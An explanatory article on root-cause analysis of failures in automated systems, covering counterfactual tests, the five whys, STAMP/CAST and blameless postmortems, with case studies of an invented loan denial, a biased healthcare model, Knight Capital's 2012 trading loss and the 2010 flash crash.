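# Root-cause analysis of failures in automated decision systems built from many components

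## What root-cause analysis is and why split ownership makes it hard

Root-cause analysis means working back from a failure to the conditions that produced it, so that someone can change them and prevent a repeat. Factories, airlines and space agencies used it long before software companies did. Engineers now apply it to automated decision systems, which approve loans, send trade orders and run AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line). A pipeline is the chain of data feeds, models, rules, software and people that produces these decisions. A component is any part of the pipeline that someone can change, test or replace separately, and its owner is the team or company with the authority and knowledge to inspect and change it. One pipeline can have many owners, which tends to stall investigations.

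In an invented case, a woman applies for a $9,000 loan through a budgeting app, and a bank declines her. The app belongs to a partner company, which collects her income details and passes the application on. The bank buys her file from a credit bureau, a company that compiles people's borrowing records. The file lists a credit card with a $1,500 balance but leaves the card's limit blank. Software from an outside vendor turns the file into features, the numerical inputs to the scoring model. One feature is the share of available credit in use, which the software sets to 100 percent when a card's limit is missing. Her limit is $10,000, so the true figure is 15 percent. The bank's data scientists built the model, which gives her a score of 612. The bank's credit-risk committee had raised the minimum score for approval from 600 to 620 in the spring, so her score is too low.

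If she asks why she was declined, the bureau can confirm the blank field but doesn't know what the vendor does with blanks. The vendor can show that its software followed the specification, but it never sees the score. The data scientists see a plausible 100 percent. The committee sees 612 against 620, and the partner sees only the word "declined", which it passes on to her. All five accounts are accurate, but she couldn't learn from any of them that she was declined because a credit limit was missing.

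### What counts as a cause

The refusal is an incident, meaning an event in which a deployed or tested system causes, or nearly causes, harm. Its proximate cause, the condition immediately before the outcome, is a score eight points too low. That explains very little, so investigators look further back for what NASA (2017), in its rules for investigating mishaps, calls intermediate causes. These are earlier conditions that led directly to the proximate cause and without which it would not have occurred. A root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the incident and which someone judges worth fixing. An incident can have several root causes. A contributing factor made the incident more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it. NASA's definition adds that eliminating the factor would not by itself have prevented the outcome.

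These definitions rest on counterfactual dependence, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the condition. A counterfactual test checks this directly by rerunning the case with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. With her real limit filled in, the woman scores 655 and gets the loan. If the vendor's software marks the blank as "unknown" instead of 100 percent, she scores 634 and also gets it. Under the old cut-off of 600, her 612 would have been enough. The partner's app had also dropped her freelance income, but restoring it raises her score only to 616, which is still too low, so the missing income is a contributing factor.

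Three conditions pass the test, but that doesn't mean the bank should fix all three, since 620 may be a sensible cut-off. Chris Johnson's handbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* separates two steps. Analysts first use counterfactual reasoning to separate causal factors from background conditions. They then analyze the causal factors further and identify as root causes those that threaten future safety. The second step requires a judgment about the future, which the bank and the vendor may well make differently.

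The test is also known to miss causes when two conditions were each enough to produce the failure. Suppose the bank automatically refuses anyone who has moved house in the past six months, and the woman moved two months before applying. Filling in the credit limit would not change the result, because the address rule would still block her. Removing only the address rule would not change it either, so both conditions look irrelevant when tested one at a time. Investigators have to vary them together, which is harder when different companies control them. A related error is to stop at a cause that could not have produced the failure alone. *Preparing For and Reacting to Residual and Unknown Risk* (French, 2021), part of NASA's training material, lists three questions to ask about any suspected cause: whether it preceded or coincided with the effect, whether it was necessary, and whether it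 was sufficient by itself. If it was not sufficient, the investigator needs to keep looking for the other conditions that helped produce the effect.

### The main methods

The simplest method is the five whys, which comes from Toyota's factories. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why about each answer, usually for about five rounds. The bank declined the woman because her score was under 620. The score was low because the model's input showed all her credit in use. The input showed that because the vendor's software records 100 percent use when the credit limit is blank. The limit was blank because the card issuer had stopped reporting it. Nobody at the bank knows why the issuer stopped, so the questioning ends there.

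The four questions took perhaps an hour and uncovered a real problem, but each answer left other possible answers unexplored. Someone who had first asked why the cut-off was 620 would have been led to the committee's minutes. Someone who had asked why no one was counting blank limits would have been led to the bank's data checks. French's slides list "single string logic" among the pitfalls that NASA designed its own method to avoid. That method uses a branching tree in which each event can have several causes.

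James Reason's Swiss cheese model, from the psychology of human error, treats each safeguard as a slice of cheese with holes in it. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. In the loan case, the slices might be the bureau's completeness checks, the vendor's handling of blanks and the bank's review of borderline scores. The model moves attention away from the last person to touch the case. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object that it assumes failure is random, while real risk depends on how a system is structured. This objection applies more to the familiar diagram than to Reason's own account, since he traced many of the holes to decisions by designers and managers. A broader criticism appears in a slide deck hosted by the Norwegian research organization SINTEF, which describes falling dominoes, cheese slices and bow-tie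 diagrams as versions of the same chain-of-events model.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative to that model. Leveson (2004) argued that an accident model shapes which data investigators collect and which factors they count as causes. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a management team, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses those actions using a process model, which is its understanding of the current state. Losses occur when interactions in the system violate a safety constraint, often because a controller's process model no longer matches reality.

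No component has to break for this to happen. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyzes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic device then closed the outlet to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the reactor blew up. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The vendor's rule for blank limits is a smaller example of the same problem, because the software did what its developers wanted in a setting where that was wrong.

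CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the accident-investigation method that goes with STAMP. The analyst states the loss and the constraint that should have prevented it, then draws the control structure. For each controller, the analyst identifies its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context in which it acted and the flaws in its process model, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*. For the loan, the constraint might be that the bank must not refuse anyone because of data it does not have.

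| Owner | What it was responsible for | What it knew or assumed | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Complete files | Card issuers sometimes omit limits; lenders allow for it | Flag the missing limit |
| Feature vendor | Accurate inputs | Blanks are rare, and 100 percent is the cautious choice | Pass "unknown" to the model |
| Data scientists | A valid score | A value of 100 percent means a card at its limit | Count how often exactly 100 percent occurs |
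| Credit-risk committee | A sound cut-off | Scores near the line are as reliable as the rest | Send near misses to a person |
| Partner | Complete applications and a usable answer for the customer | The bank handles disputes | Offer a way to contest the file |

The table doesn't follow a single chain of causes, as the five whys did from the refusal to the card issuer. Its third column may be the most useful, because every assumption in it concerns work that somebody else does. A CAST analysis would also record the missing feedback. A bank never learns whether a customer it turned away would have repaid, so it cannot discover the mistake from its own results.

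The same pattern appeared across companies in a real crash, that of Comair flight 5191 in 2006. The plane took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, which was too short for it. In a CAST analysis presented in the MIT slides, Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, found no failure in the aircraft. Construction had changed the taxi route, and the crew's chart did not show the change. The airport relied on the official system of notices to warn pilots. It faxed the local notice to Comair, which left it off the crew's flight papers and trusted the airport's recorded broadcast to carry such notices. The control tower had not put all of them on the broadcast. Jeppesen, the chart publisher, believed its software always alerted staff to incoming data that needed an analyst's attention.

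A postmortem is a written account, made after an incident, of what happened, why, and what will change. In a blameless postmortem, common in software companies, the organization promises not to punish people for what they disclose, and asks them what they saw at each moment and why their actions made sense to them. This is more a rule for collecting evidence than a theory of causes. The MIT slides summarize the reasoning as "Blame is the Enemy of Safety" and leave blame to the courts. A manager can keep such a promise within one company, but a bank and its vendor have a contract with a liability clause, which gives the vendor's engineers good reason to consult a lawyer before they write anything down.

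### The dispute over single root causes

Many safety researchers reject the phrase "root cause". In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook calls attributing an accident to one "fundamentally wrong". He argues that complex systems have many defences and always contain some flaws, so an accident requires several faults together, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. He thinks singling one out reflects a social need to blame something specific and has little to do with how the failure happened. Dekker (2017) takes the same position in *The Field Guide*. John Allspaw, who ran operations for large websites, brought the argument to software. On his blog Kitchen Soap (2009), he called Cook's paper required reading for his industry and guessed that its point about root causes would be controversial there. In a 2012 post on the same blog, he traced the search for single causes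 to Newton and Descartes.

The critics also point to hindsight bias, which makes warning signs look more obvious to people who know the outcome than they were to those involved. Cook considers this the main obstacle to accident investigation. The blank limit looks glaring after the loan complaint, but until then it was one empty field among thousands, and no one had complained about any of them. Hindsight also makes it easy to blame the person nearest the failure. Investigators of large complex systems typically blame human error for over 70 percent of critical incidents, according to the chapter *Hindsight Bias* in the textbook *Behind Human Error*.

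Any chain of causes can be traced back indefinitely, and people tend to stop at something they know how to fix. The MIT slides compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which organizations fix symptoms and have the same accident again. NASA has written rules for when to stop. In French's version, investigators keep asking why until they reach the organizational root causes, reach a condition that is not an anomaly, run out of data, or find a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct. The last rule is reasonable for an agency that controls most of its own supply chain. If all five owners of the loan pipeline adopted it, each would stop at the limits of its own contract, and all five could miss a fault in how two components fit together.

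Defenders of root-cause analysis reply that an organization has to act after a failure. French wants recommendations that are clear, verifiable and achievable, that address a finding, and that state who should act. Regulators also want more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes and contributing factors, according to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026). A report concluding only that everything interacted with everything else would satisfy neither French nor the regulators.

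The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. If every fault was necessary, as Cook says, then removing any one of them would have prevented that accident, so each passes the counterfactual test. His argument rules out a single root cause but allows several. His point about remedies is harder to answer. The mix of hidden flaws keeps changing, he writes, so the same accident was unlikely to recur anyway, and a fix aimed at the last step mostly adds complexity. A special rule for blank credit limits would be that sort of fix, and it would add to technical debt, the future maintenance work that quick engineering choices create. Counting missing values in every field would take more work but would also catch failures that have not happened yet.

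### Many hands and supply chains

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerized society: the problem of many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership of software without liability for it. The first matters most for the loan. When many people contribute to a harm, there may be no one who both caused it and could have foreseen it, so no one meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the four barriers and finds that machine learning adds new difficulties to them.

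The problem of many hands can arise within one firm, but in 2023 Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended it to algorithmic supply chains, in which separate companies, linked by flows of data, jointly produce an outcome. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) credits them with showing that responsibility for developing, deploying and running such systems falls on many actors instead of one organization. It adds that researchers have still done little to document who supplies whom. This is a practical obstacle for investigators. The bank in the example knows its vendor, but it may not know whose code the vendor's software runs on.

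*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why information about a risk does not reach those further down such a chain. A supplier may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know it has created the risk. The risk may also come from the combination of several suppliers' technologies and stay invisible until a customer uses the product. Disclosure rules could help with the first problem but not the third, because there is nothing to disclose until the technologies are combined. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, which are close to what analysts using CAST examine about a controller. Other researchers try to quantify each component's share of a failure.

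### CAST applied to AI incidents

Analysts used CAST on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima disaster and the 2008 financial crisis (*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, 2025) before anyone tried it on many AI failures. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) sorted 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Hazards are system states that can lead to a loss. The most common losses were injury or death and property damage, followed by loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits. None of these losses is unique to AI. Walsh and Schulker expect AI failures to differ from others in the particular unsafe actions and their remedies.

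They then carried out a full CAST analysis of one case. A health system used a model to choose patients for an extra-care program. Developers had trained it on insurance claims to predict future costs, as a stand-in for medical need. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk entered the program automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. Black patients in the program were sicker than white patients with the same score, because some groups use less care than they need and so cost less.

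A five-whys inquiry would probably have stopped at the choice of cost as the target, which was a real cause but not the only one. Walsh and Schulker also examined the other controllers. The administrators had approved a model whose workings they could not see, and they received no reports on how it performed in use. The doctors trusted the model and, according to this analysis, shared some of its bias, so the obvious remedy of having a doctor check every score would be less effective. The recommendations included predicting something other than cost, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymized results so that someone could notice a disparity.

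Walsh and Schulker's analysis is a persuasive demonstration of CAST but a limited test of it, because other researchers had already found the disparity and its source. They used CAST only to explain a known fault. They also report no interviews with the people whose reasoning they describe. They attribute the poor target partly to the engineers' limited awareness of the medical and social context, whereas Kroll and colleagues write that the developers were explicitly worried about bias and failed to see that cost would hide it. Only the developers could settle this disagreement. Leveson's analysis of Moerdijk has the same limit, since some of management's reasons "can only [be] surmised" from the official report. She also acknowledges that scientific evaluation of the STAMP tools is just beginning, and the comparison she rates most highly tested STPA, the related method for finding hazards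 in advance, rather than CAST.

Limited access to information is generally the main constraint on investigating AI failures. Aviation has mandatory reporting with published findings, while AI failures have mostly been documented in news stories. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, note that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. From public reports, they could nearly always establish what a system was for, and in many cases what technology it used, but they had to leave the technical cause of the failure to expert inference. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, adds that a system's behavior depends on the setting in which a company deploys it and can change after a data update or retraining. By the time someone investigates, the version that failed may no longer be running, and then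 even the owner cannot repeat the decision with one thing changed.

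## Knight Capital, 2012: a diagnosis that made the failure worse

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker and trading firm, had access that outside investigators usually lack. It owned the software that failed on August 1, 2012, ran the servers, and employed the people who had installed new code on them over the previous few days. It still needed about 45 minutes to stop the faulty trading, and one attempted repair spread the fault to servers that had been working correctly. The errors cost the firm more than $460 million.

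The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, published the fullest account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the account below is mostly the SEC's version.

### How the router lost count

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Some of its orders went to the exchanges through an automated router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's platform passed the router a "parent" order, and the router sent one or more smaller "child" orders to fill it. An order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders of 100 shares each. Some part of the system has to count the shares traded and stop the router when the total reaches 1,000.

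Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, had once worked with such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. This disabled the counter for Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was full. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, so it did not discover the fault.

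In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on August 1. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting carried by an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A server with the new code sent orders flagged "yes" to the new program, but a server with the old code started Power Peg when it received them.

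On July 27, Knight began installing the new code on eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one of them. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and no one noticed.

*The Knight Capital Disaster*, a retelling based partly on insiders' accounts, explains the gap differently. In this version, the technician ran a script that could not connect to one server, which was down for maintenance, but reported success anyway. The writer heard the story second- or third-hand and counts ten servers where the SEC counts eight, so this account is weaker evidence than the SEC's order. If it is right, a colleague would have had to check the version running on each server to find the problem, because the script's report showed nothing wrong.

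### The 45 minutes

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's systems began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled." The missed server caused them while processing a separate batch of orders meant for pre-market trading. The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the open. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them as they came in. The word "disabled" may also have looked normal, since Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier.

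After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's order-handling system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but nothing passed that information to SMARS.

Only 212 parent orders went through Power Peg. SMARS turned them into millions of child orders, which resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10 percent. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14, as Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of some 148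 affected stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*, so Knight was left with nearly all its trades in the others. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million and by October put it at $461.1 million.

The head of the New York Stock Exchange said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012). *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (Slashdot, 2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage in which unnamed sources put the call at about 9:35. They said Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to work out which system was at fault, and that the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

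Senior staff at Knight also saw positions pile up at the market open in the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any order. The account held positions from other sources too, so staff could tell from a large total that something was wrong, but not where it came from. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts, fell behind when volumes were high, and did not display account limits, so staff had to know already that the 33 Account's limit was $2 million.

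### Removing the new code

Trading went wrong on the first morning Knight used its new software, so the new code was an obvious suspect. Staff uninstalled it from the seven servers where it was working. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those seven servers, as it had on the eighth.

Engineers call this standard repair a rollback, and it relies on the old version being safe under present conditions. Knight's old router had been safe in July because no orders used the flag. By August 1 orders were using it, and they kept arriving after the rollback. Knight would have had to stop those orders as well, but nobody had reason to do so without knowing that the flag had two meanings.

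*The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that engineers first switched off new trading algorithms, then used logs to trace the problem to SMARS and returned it to what they thought was a "known-good version". If this account is accurate, they made the failure worse because they had found the right component but did not yet know what was wrong with it. Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg that staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause (*Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*, in Gulf News).

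It is unclear how much of the loss came from the rollback. The SEC does not say when the rollback happened or estimate its cost. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that total trading on the exchange was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. Trading peaked at 9:58, at about six times its normal level. The increase is consistent with a fault spreading from one server to eight, but also with other traders reacting to the price swings.

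International Business Times reported in *What follows should strike you as crazy* that the market-data firm Nanex noticed sudden drops in trading at 9:48 and 9:52 and thought Knight was restarting its system. Removing the new code may have caused the drops instead, but no published timeline settles this. Nanex also used its detailed trading data to develop a plausible but incorrect theory that Knight had accidentally released a testing program into the live market.

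Knight's own early account was misleading in another way. In a regulatory filing on August 9, which Mondo Visione excerpted in *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm blamed "the installation that day of trading software" and said it had since removed it. A reader would naturally assume that the removal had fixed the problem.

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when its technology staff should do this, so the staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. The final loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute.

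Stopping also causes losses. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a fault. He and three colleagues praised the halt as a "sacrifice decision", meaning that the exchange accepted a certain loss to avoid a possibly larger one. The New York Times published an article dismissing the halt as unnecessary. Allspaw objects that critics who know the outcome will call one firm too slow and the next too hasty. He is right about the critics, but Knight's delay did more damage than the exchange's halt. The exchange lost part of a day, while Knight had to raise $400 million within a week by selling stock that investors could convert into about 73 percent of the company.

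### Testing the candidate causes

The table applies the counterfactual test to the conditions in the SEC's account. Some of the answers are inferences from how the router worked.

| Condition | If it had been different | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Knight left Power Peg on its servers after 2003 | The flag would have had nothing old to activate | Started the failure |
| Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest | Power Peg would have stopped once each order was full | Started the failure |
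| Engineers reused the old flag | The missed server would not have started Power Peg | Started the failure, and let the rollback spread it |
| A technician missed one server | No server would have run Power Peg at the open | Started the failure |
| Nobody acted on the 97 emails | Staff might have found the missed server before 9:30 | Missed chance to prevent it |
| Nothing compared orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | Knight could have blocked the excess within moments | Let it continue |
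| No capital limit could stop orders automatically | Trading would have stopped at the limit | Let it continue |
| Staff removed the new code from seven servers | Power Peg would have stayed on one server | Made it worse |

The failure needed all of the first four conditions. Correcting only the missed server, the easiest condition to blame, would have left Knight exposed. If the technician had updated all eight servers and engineers had rolled the router back a week later because of an unrelated bug, flagged orders would have started Power Peg on all eight.

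With a new flag, the missed server might still have mishandled some orders, but neither it nor the rollback would have activated Power Peg. The SEC describes the reuse of the old flag but does not list a new one among the measures that could have prevented the incident. It lists a second check of the installation, a procedure that fed the emails into Knight's monitoring, and a retest in 2005. The email procedure is the least convincing, because someone would have had to read an email, understand it and act on it in under 90 minutes.

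The missing capital limit caused none of the wrong orders, but it greatly increased the loss. Knight finished with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the 33 Account. Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would probably have acted within the first minute. A limit for the whole firm would have been much higher, but even one of $500 million would have prevented over 90 percent of the unwanted positions.

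Whether the missing limit is a root cause therefore depends on which event the investigator is trying to explain. It did not contribute to the first wrong order from the eighth server, but it is as much a root cause of the $460 million loss as the faulty code. A limit would also have reduced the damage from other software errors that Knight had not thought of.

In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, written four days after the order, J. R. Varma ranks the causes by how bad each mistake was. Varma considers the failure to retest in 2005 the biggest and the missing second check in 2012 "perhaps" the least serious. This ranking is a judgment about blame, since the mistakes were equally necessary to start the failure.

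### The market access rule

The SEC brought its case against Knight under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, because it could not penalize the firm simply for having a bug. It had adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Brokers that trade directly on an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under the rule, according to the SEC's announcement (2013). It paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and software development.

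Knight had reviewed its compliance before the rule took effect in July 2011. Staff from the compliance, technology and business teams mostly listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that Knight satisfied the rule. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight mainly checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router. The 212 parent orders passed those checks because they were valid customer orders, and the excess arose afterwards.

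Varma disputes the SEC's demand for controls inside the router. He argues that code that receives instructions only from other code would not normally repeat that code's checks, just as a program does not ask for a password again at every step. The comparison works for checks on incoming orders, but less well for SMARS, which created new orders and was the last component before the market, so no earlier check could catch a mistake it introduced. A commenter called JC made a similar point in reply to another critic of the SEC's order, describing routers as "little nuclear bombs" that need an independent gateway to limit the damage. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that checks at this last stage later became universal in the industry.

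### The loss in October 2011

Knight had lost money to erroneous orders before. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data in a disaster-recovery exercise. When trading began on Monday, one of its desks was still using that data to generate automated price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade went through, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. All three changes concerned the system that had just failed. Knight did not look broadly at whether it could stop bad orders from any other system, and it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. The SEC criticized the firm for "changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring."

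A five-whys inquiry could easily have produced the same changes, since it would have led back to the leftover data. An investigator could also have asked why nothing stopped the trades once they started. That question applied equally to SMARS, and the market access rule already required Knight to answer it. The October loss was about one-sixtieth the size of the later one, so it gave Knight a comparatively cheap chance to answer the question.

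Hindsight makes this criticism easier, because Knight presumably had many minor faults in those years and the SEC chose the ones that resembled what came later. But the SEC faulted the firm for never reviewing its order controls as a whole, and Knight could have done that review after any such loss without predicting the Power Peg failure.

### What the order leaves unexplained

Allspaw raised a broader objection in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on Kitchen Soap. He argued that engineers should not treat the SEC's order as a postmortem, because the agency's job was to compare Knight's conduct with SEC rules. Listing what people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them. He also objected that regulators apply standards such as "reasonably designed" according to the outcome, since the same controls had seemed adequate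 the day before. He added that most engineers would try rolling back after a bad release.

Allspaw's attack on counterfactuals goes too far if it covers the test used here. Asking whether an automatic limit would have stopped the trading doesn't judge anyone's competence, and it identifies something to fix. He is more convincing about the diagnosis itself. The SEC says that staff removed the new code from seven servers, but it doesn't say what they had seen, which explanations they had discussed or why they chose that repair. Allspaw wanted to know what made the technician confident that all the servers had the new code, whether the warning emails had ever appeared before, and what suggested a rollback. A CAST analysis would need the same information.

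In aviation, the body that investigates accidents is separate from the one that enforces the rules. Allspaw pointed out that electronic trading had no equivalent, so the enforcement order became the standard account. Richard Cook, commenting on Allspaw's post, doubted that a separate body could produce an objective account either. He wrote that investigators leave out causes such as gravity because they select the ones they think someone can change.

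## The flash crash of 2010: feedback between systems with no common owner

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 involved systems belonging to thousands of separate traders, whereas Knight owned every component that failed in 2012. US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. Regulators, an exchange and several groups of academics have published explanations, but they still disagree. The crash is hard to explain partly because automated systems can push one another into a failure while each does what its owner intended.

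### Direct and hidden loops

Sculley, Holt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feedback in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it will later learn from. A bank's scoring model does this because only the people it approves produce repayment records. In a hidden feedback loop, systems with no direct connection influence each other's inputs through the outside world.

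"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" illustrates a hidden feedback loop with two investment companies, each using its own model to predict share prices. If one company improves its model, or introduces a bug, its trading changes. This moves prices, which the other company's model takes as input, so the other company's trading changes too and moves prices again. Engineers at either company who checked their own logs would see only market prices coming in and orders going out.

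Researchers can study a direct loop with ordinary statistics, and Sculley and colleagues suggest making some decisions at random or keeping part of the data away from the model's influence. A hidden loop is harder to deal with because the two teams may not know about each other. Both kinds are harder to notice when they work slowly. Sculley and colleagues had in mind models that learn from new data, but fixed rules can also form a loop if each reacts to what the others do, as the rules did within seconds on May 6.

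### Thirteen minutes of selling

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010. Their account centers on the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 stock index. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which belongs to CME Group.

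At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, reportedly Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. It used a program set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Investors were already nervous about European debt, and offers to buy were becoming scarce.

Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell quickly and hold little at any time. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, whose early analysis the regulators used, identified 16 high-frequency trading accounts in *The Flash Crash* (2010). These accounts bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes and then began to sell aggressively, often to one another. In 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the market's volume, while their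 combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect.

The fund had tied its selling to trading volume because volume normally indicates how much the market can absorb. On May 6, much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, so the program sold faster even though there were few new buyers. By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. Unfilled buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day.

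At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, E-mini prices steadied and then rose 6.4 percent in 23 minutes. Many individual shares kept falling for longer, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped below a set level. Lower prices set off those orders, and those sales pushed prices down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

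### When the loop grows

Some invented numbers show when volume in a loop like the fund's settles and when it keeps growing. Suppose other traders produce 10,000 contracts of volume a minute, and each contract the program sells adds five contracts of volume, including resales. The program first sells 900 contracts, 9 percent of 10,000. Volume rises to 14,500, so the program next sells 1,305, and volume rises to 16,525. The increases shrink because each extra contract of volume in one minute leads to only 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 extra contracts in the next, and volume settles at about 18,200.

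If each contract sold adds twelve contracts of volume instead, the multiplier is 0.09 × 12 = 1.08. Volume goes from 10,000 to 20,800 and then to about 32,500, and it keeps growing until the fund has sold everything, buyers disappear or the exchange intervenes. This runaway growth begins when each contract sold adds about eleven contracts of volume.

Nobody has established whether the market passed that point on May 6. Kirilenko and colleagues put the increase in trading at 14 times the size of the fund's program, but that figure combines the responses of every group of traders, and the fund was not the only seller. The loop probably made the fall worse, but no one has measured by how much.

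### The dispute over the cause

The exchange objected the day after the regulators' report came out. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the fund's contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The regulators' figures support this, since about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at the pause. This is CME's best argument, because the same program went on selling through the recovery and so could not have been sufficient to cause the crash by itself.

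CME's percentages are less persuasive because total sales include all the contracts that fast traders passed around. Kirilenko and colleagues counted only accounts that ended the day as substantial net sellers. Those accounts sold 94,101 contracts during the fall, and the fund's 35,000 were more than a third of that. The program's rule also helps explain its small share of sales in the minutes when prices fell fastest. It aimed for 9 percent of the *previous* minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of current volume would fall to 4.5 percent. CME also had a commercial interest in showing that its own market was not to blame.

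The regulators' case against the program rests partly on comparing the May 6 sale with an earlier one, in which the same fund sold 75,000 contracts by combining manual trading with programs that took price and time into account. The earlier sale took more than five hours, while the one on May 6 took about 20 minutes. This comparison is the closest the case comes to a counterfactual test, though market conditions differed as well as the method of selling.

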